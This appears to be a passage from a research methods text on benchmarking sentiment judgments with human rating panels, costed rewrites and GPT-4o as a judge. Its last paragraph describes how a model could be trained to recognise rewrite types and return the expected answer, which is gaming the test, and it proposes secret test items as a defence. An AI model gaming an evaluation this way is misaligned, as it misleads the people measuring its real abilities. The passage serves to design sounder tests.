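Human ratings are noisy, and averaging gap scores doesn't remove the noise, because the score ignores sign and errors in either direction can increase it. Suppose that individual ratings of a text have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and that ten readers rate each version. The measured human shift would have a standard error of about 0.36, so even a model that matched the true shifts exactly would have an average gap of about 0.29. Researchers should therefore score a second panel of readers as if it were a model. A model whose gap is no larger than the second panel's matches the first panel about as well as other readers do.

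The test would be fairly cheap. With 200 originals, it would need 1,000 rewrites, 12,000 sentiment ratings and, with three people checking each pair, 3,000 comparisons of facts. At the rates Kaushik and colleagues paid, $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, this would cost $2,900. The cost would probably be higher now, because wages have risen since 2019 and good irony takes skill to write. Gardner and colleagues' three annotators spent about 70 hours editing and checking 588 film reviews, or about seven minutes per review. At that speed, 1,000 rewrites would take about 120 hours. The searched paraphrases add a recurring cost, because every new model needs its own set and readers have to rate each set again.

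Using a language model as the judge would save most of the rating cost. Au and Noronha compared GPT-4o's judgments with one person's on whether a model had given way in each of 152 answers, and the two agreed on 77.6%. Two people agreed on 70.0% of a smaller set of 30. The judge looks about as reliable as a person, but agreement was only moderate in both cases (kappa of 0.514 and 0.395), and 30 answers are too few for a firm comparison.

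If a model judged sentiment, its ratings would replace the human shift in the formula. If GPT-4o were both the judge and the model under test and gave the same ratings in both roles, its gap would be zero whatever it got wrong. A different judge might share its mistakes, for instance by taking the same ironic praise literally. A model could safely do a first check for changed names and numbers, but people should still rate sentiment, at least for irony, euphemism and the paraphrases that an attack has selected.

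Models may also be able to detect which texts have been edited. BERT learned to tell Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews from the originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who trained a model on the five rewrite types could teach it to recognise the type and give the expected answer, such as "neutral" for a sentence whose opening adverb has been removed. Using several writers and including some rewrites that don't fit the pattern would make this harder. Keeping most of the texts secret would also help, and Kelly and colleagues publish only about 20% of their prompts for this reason.
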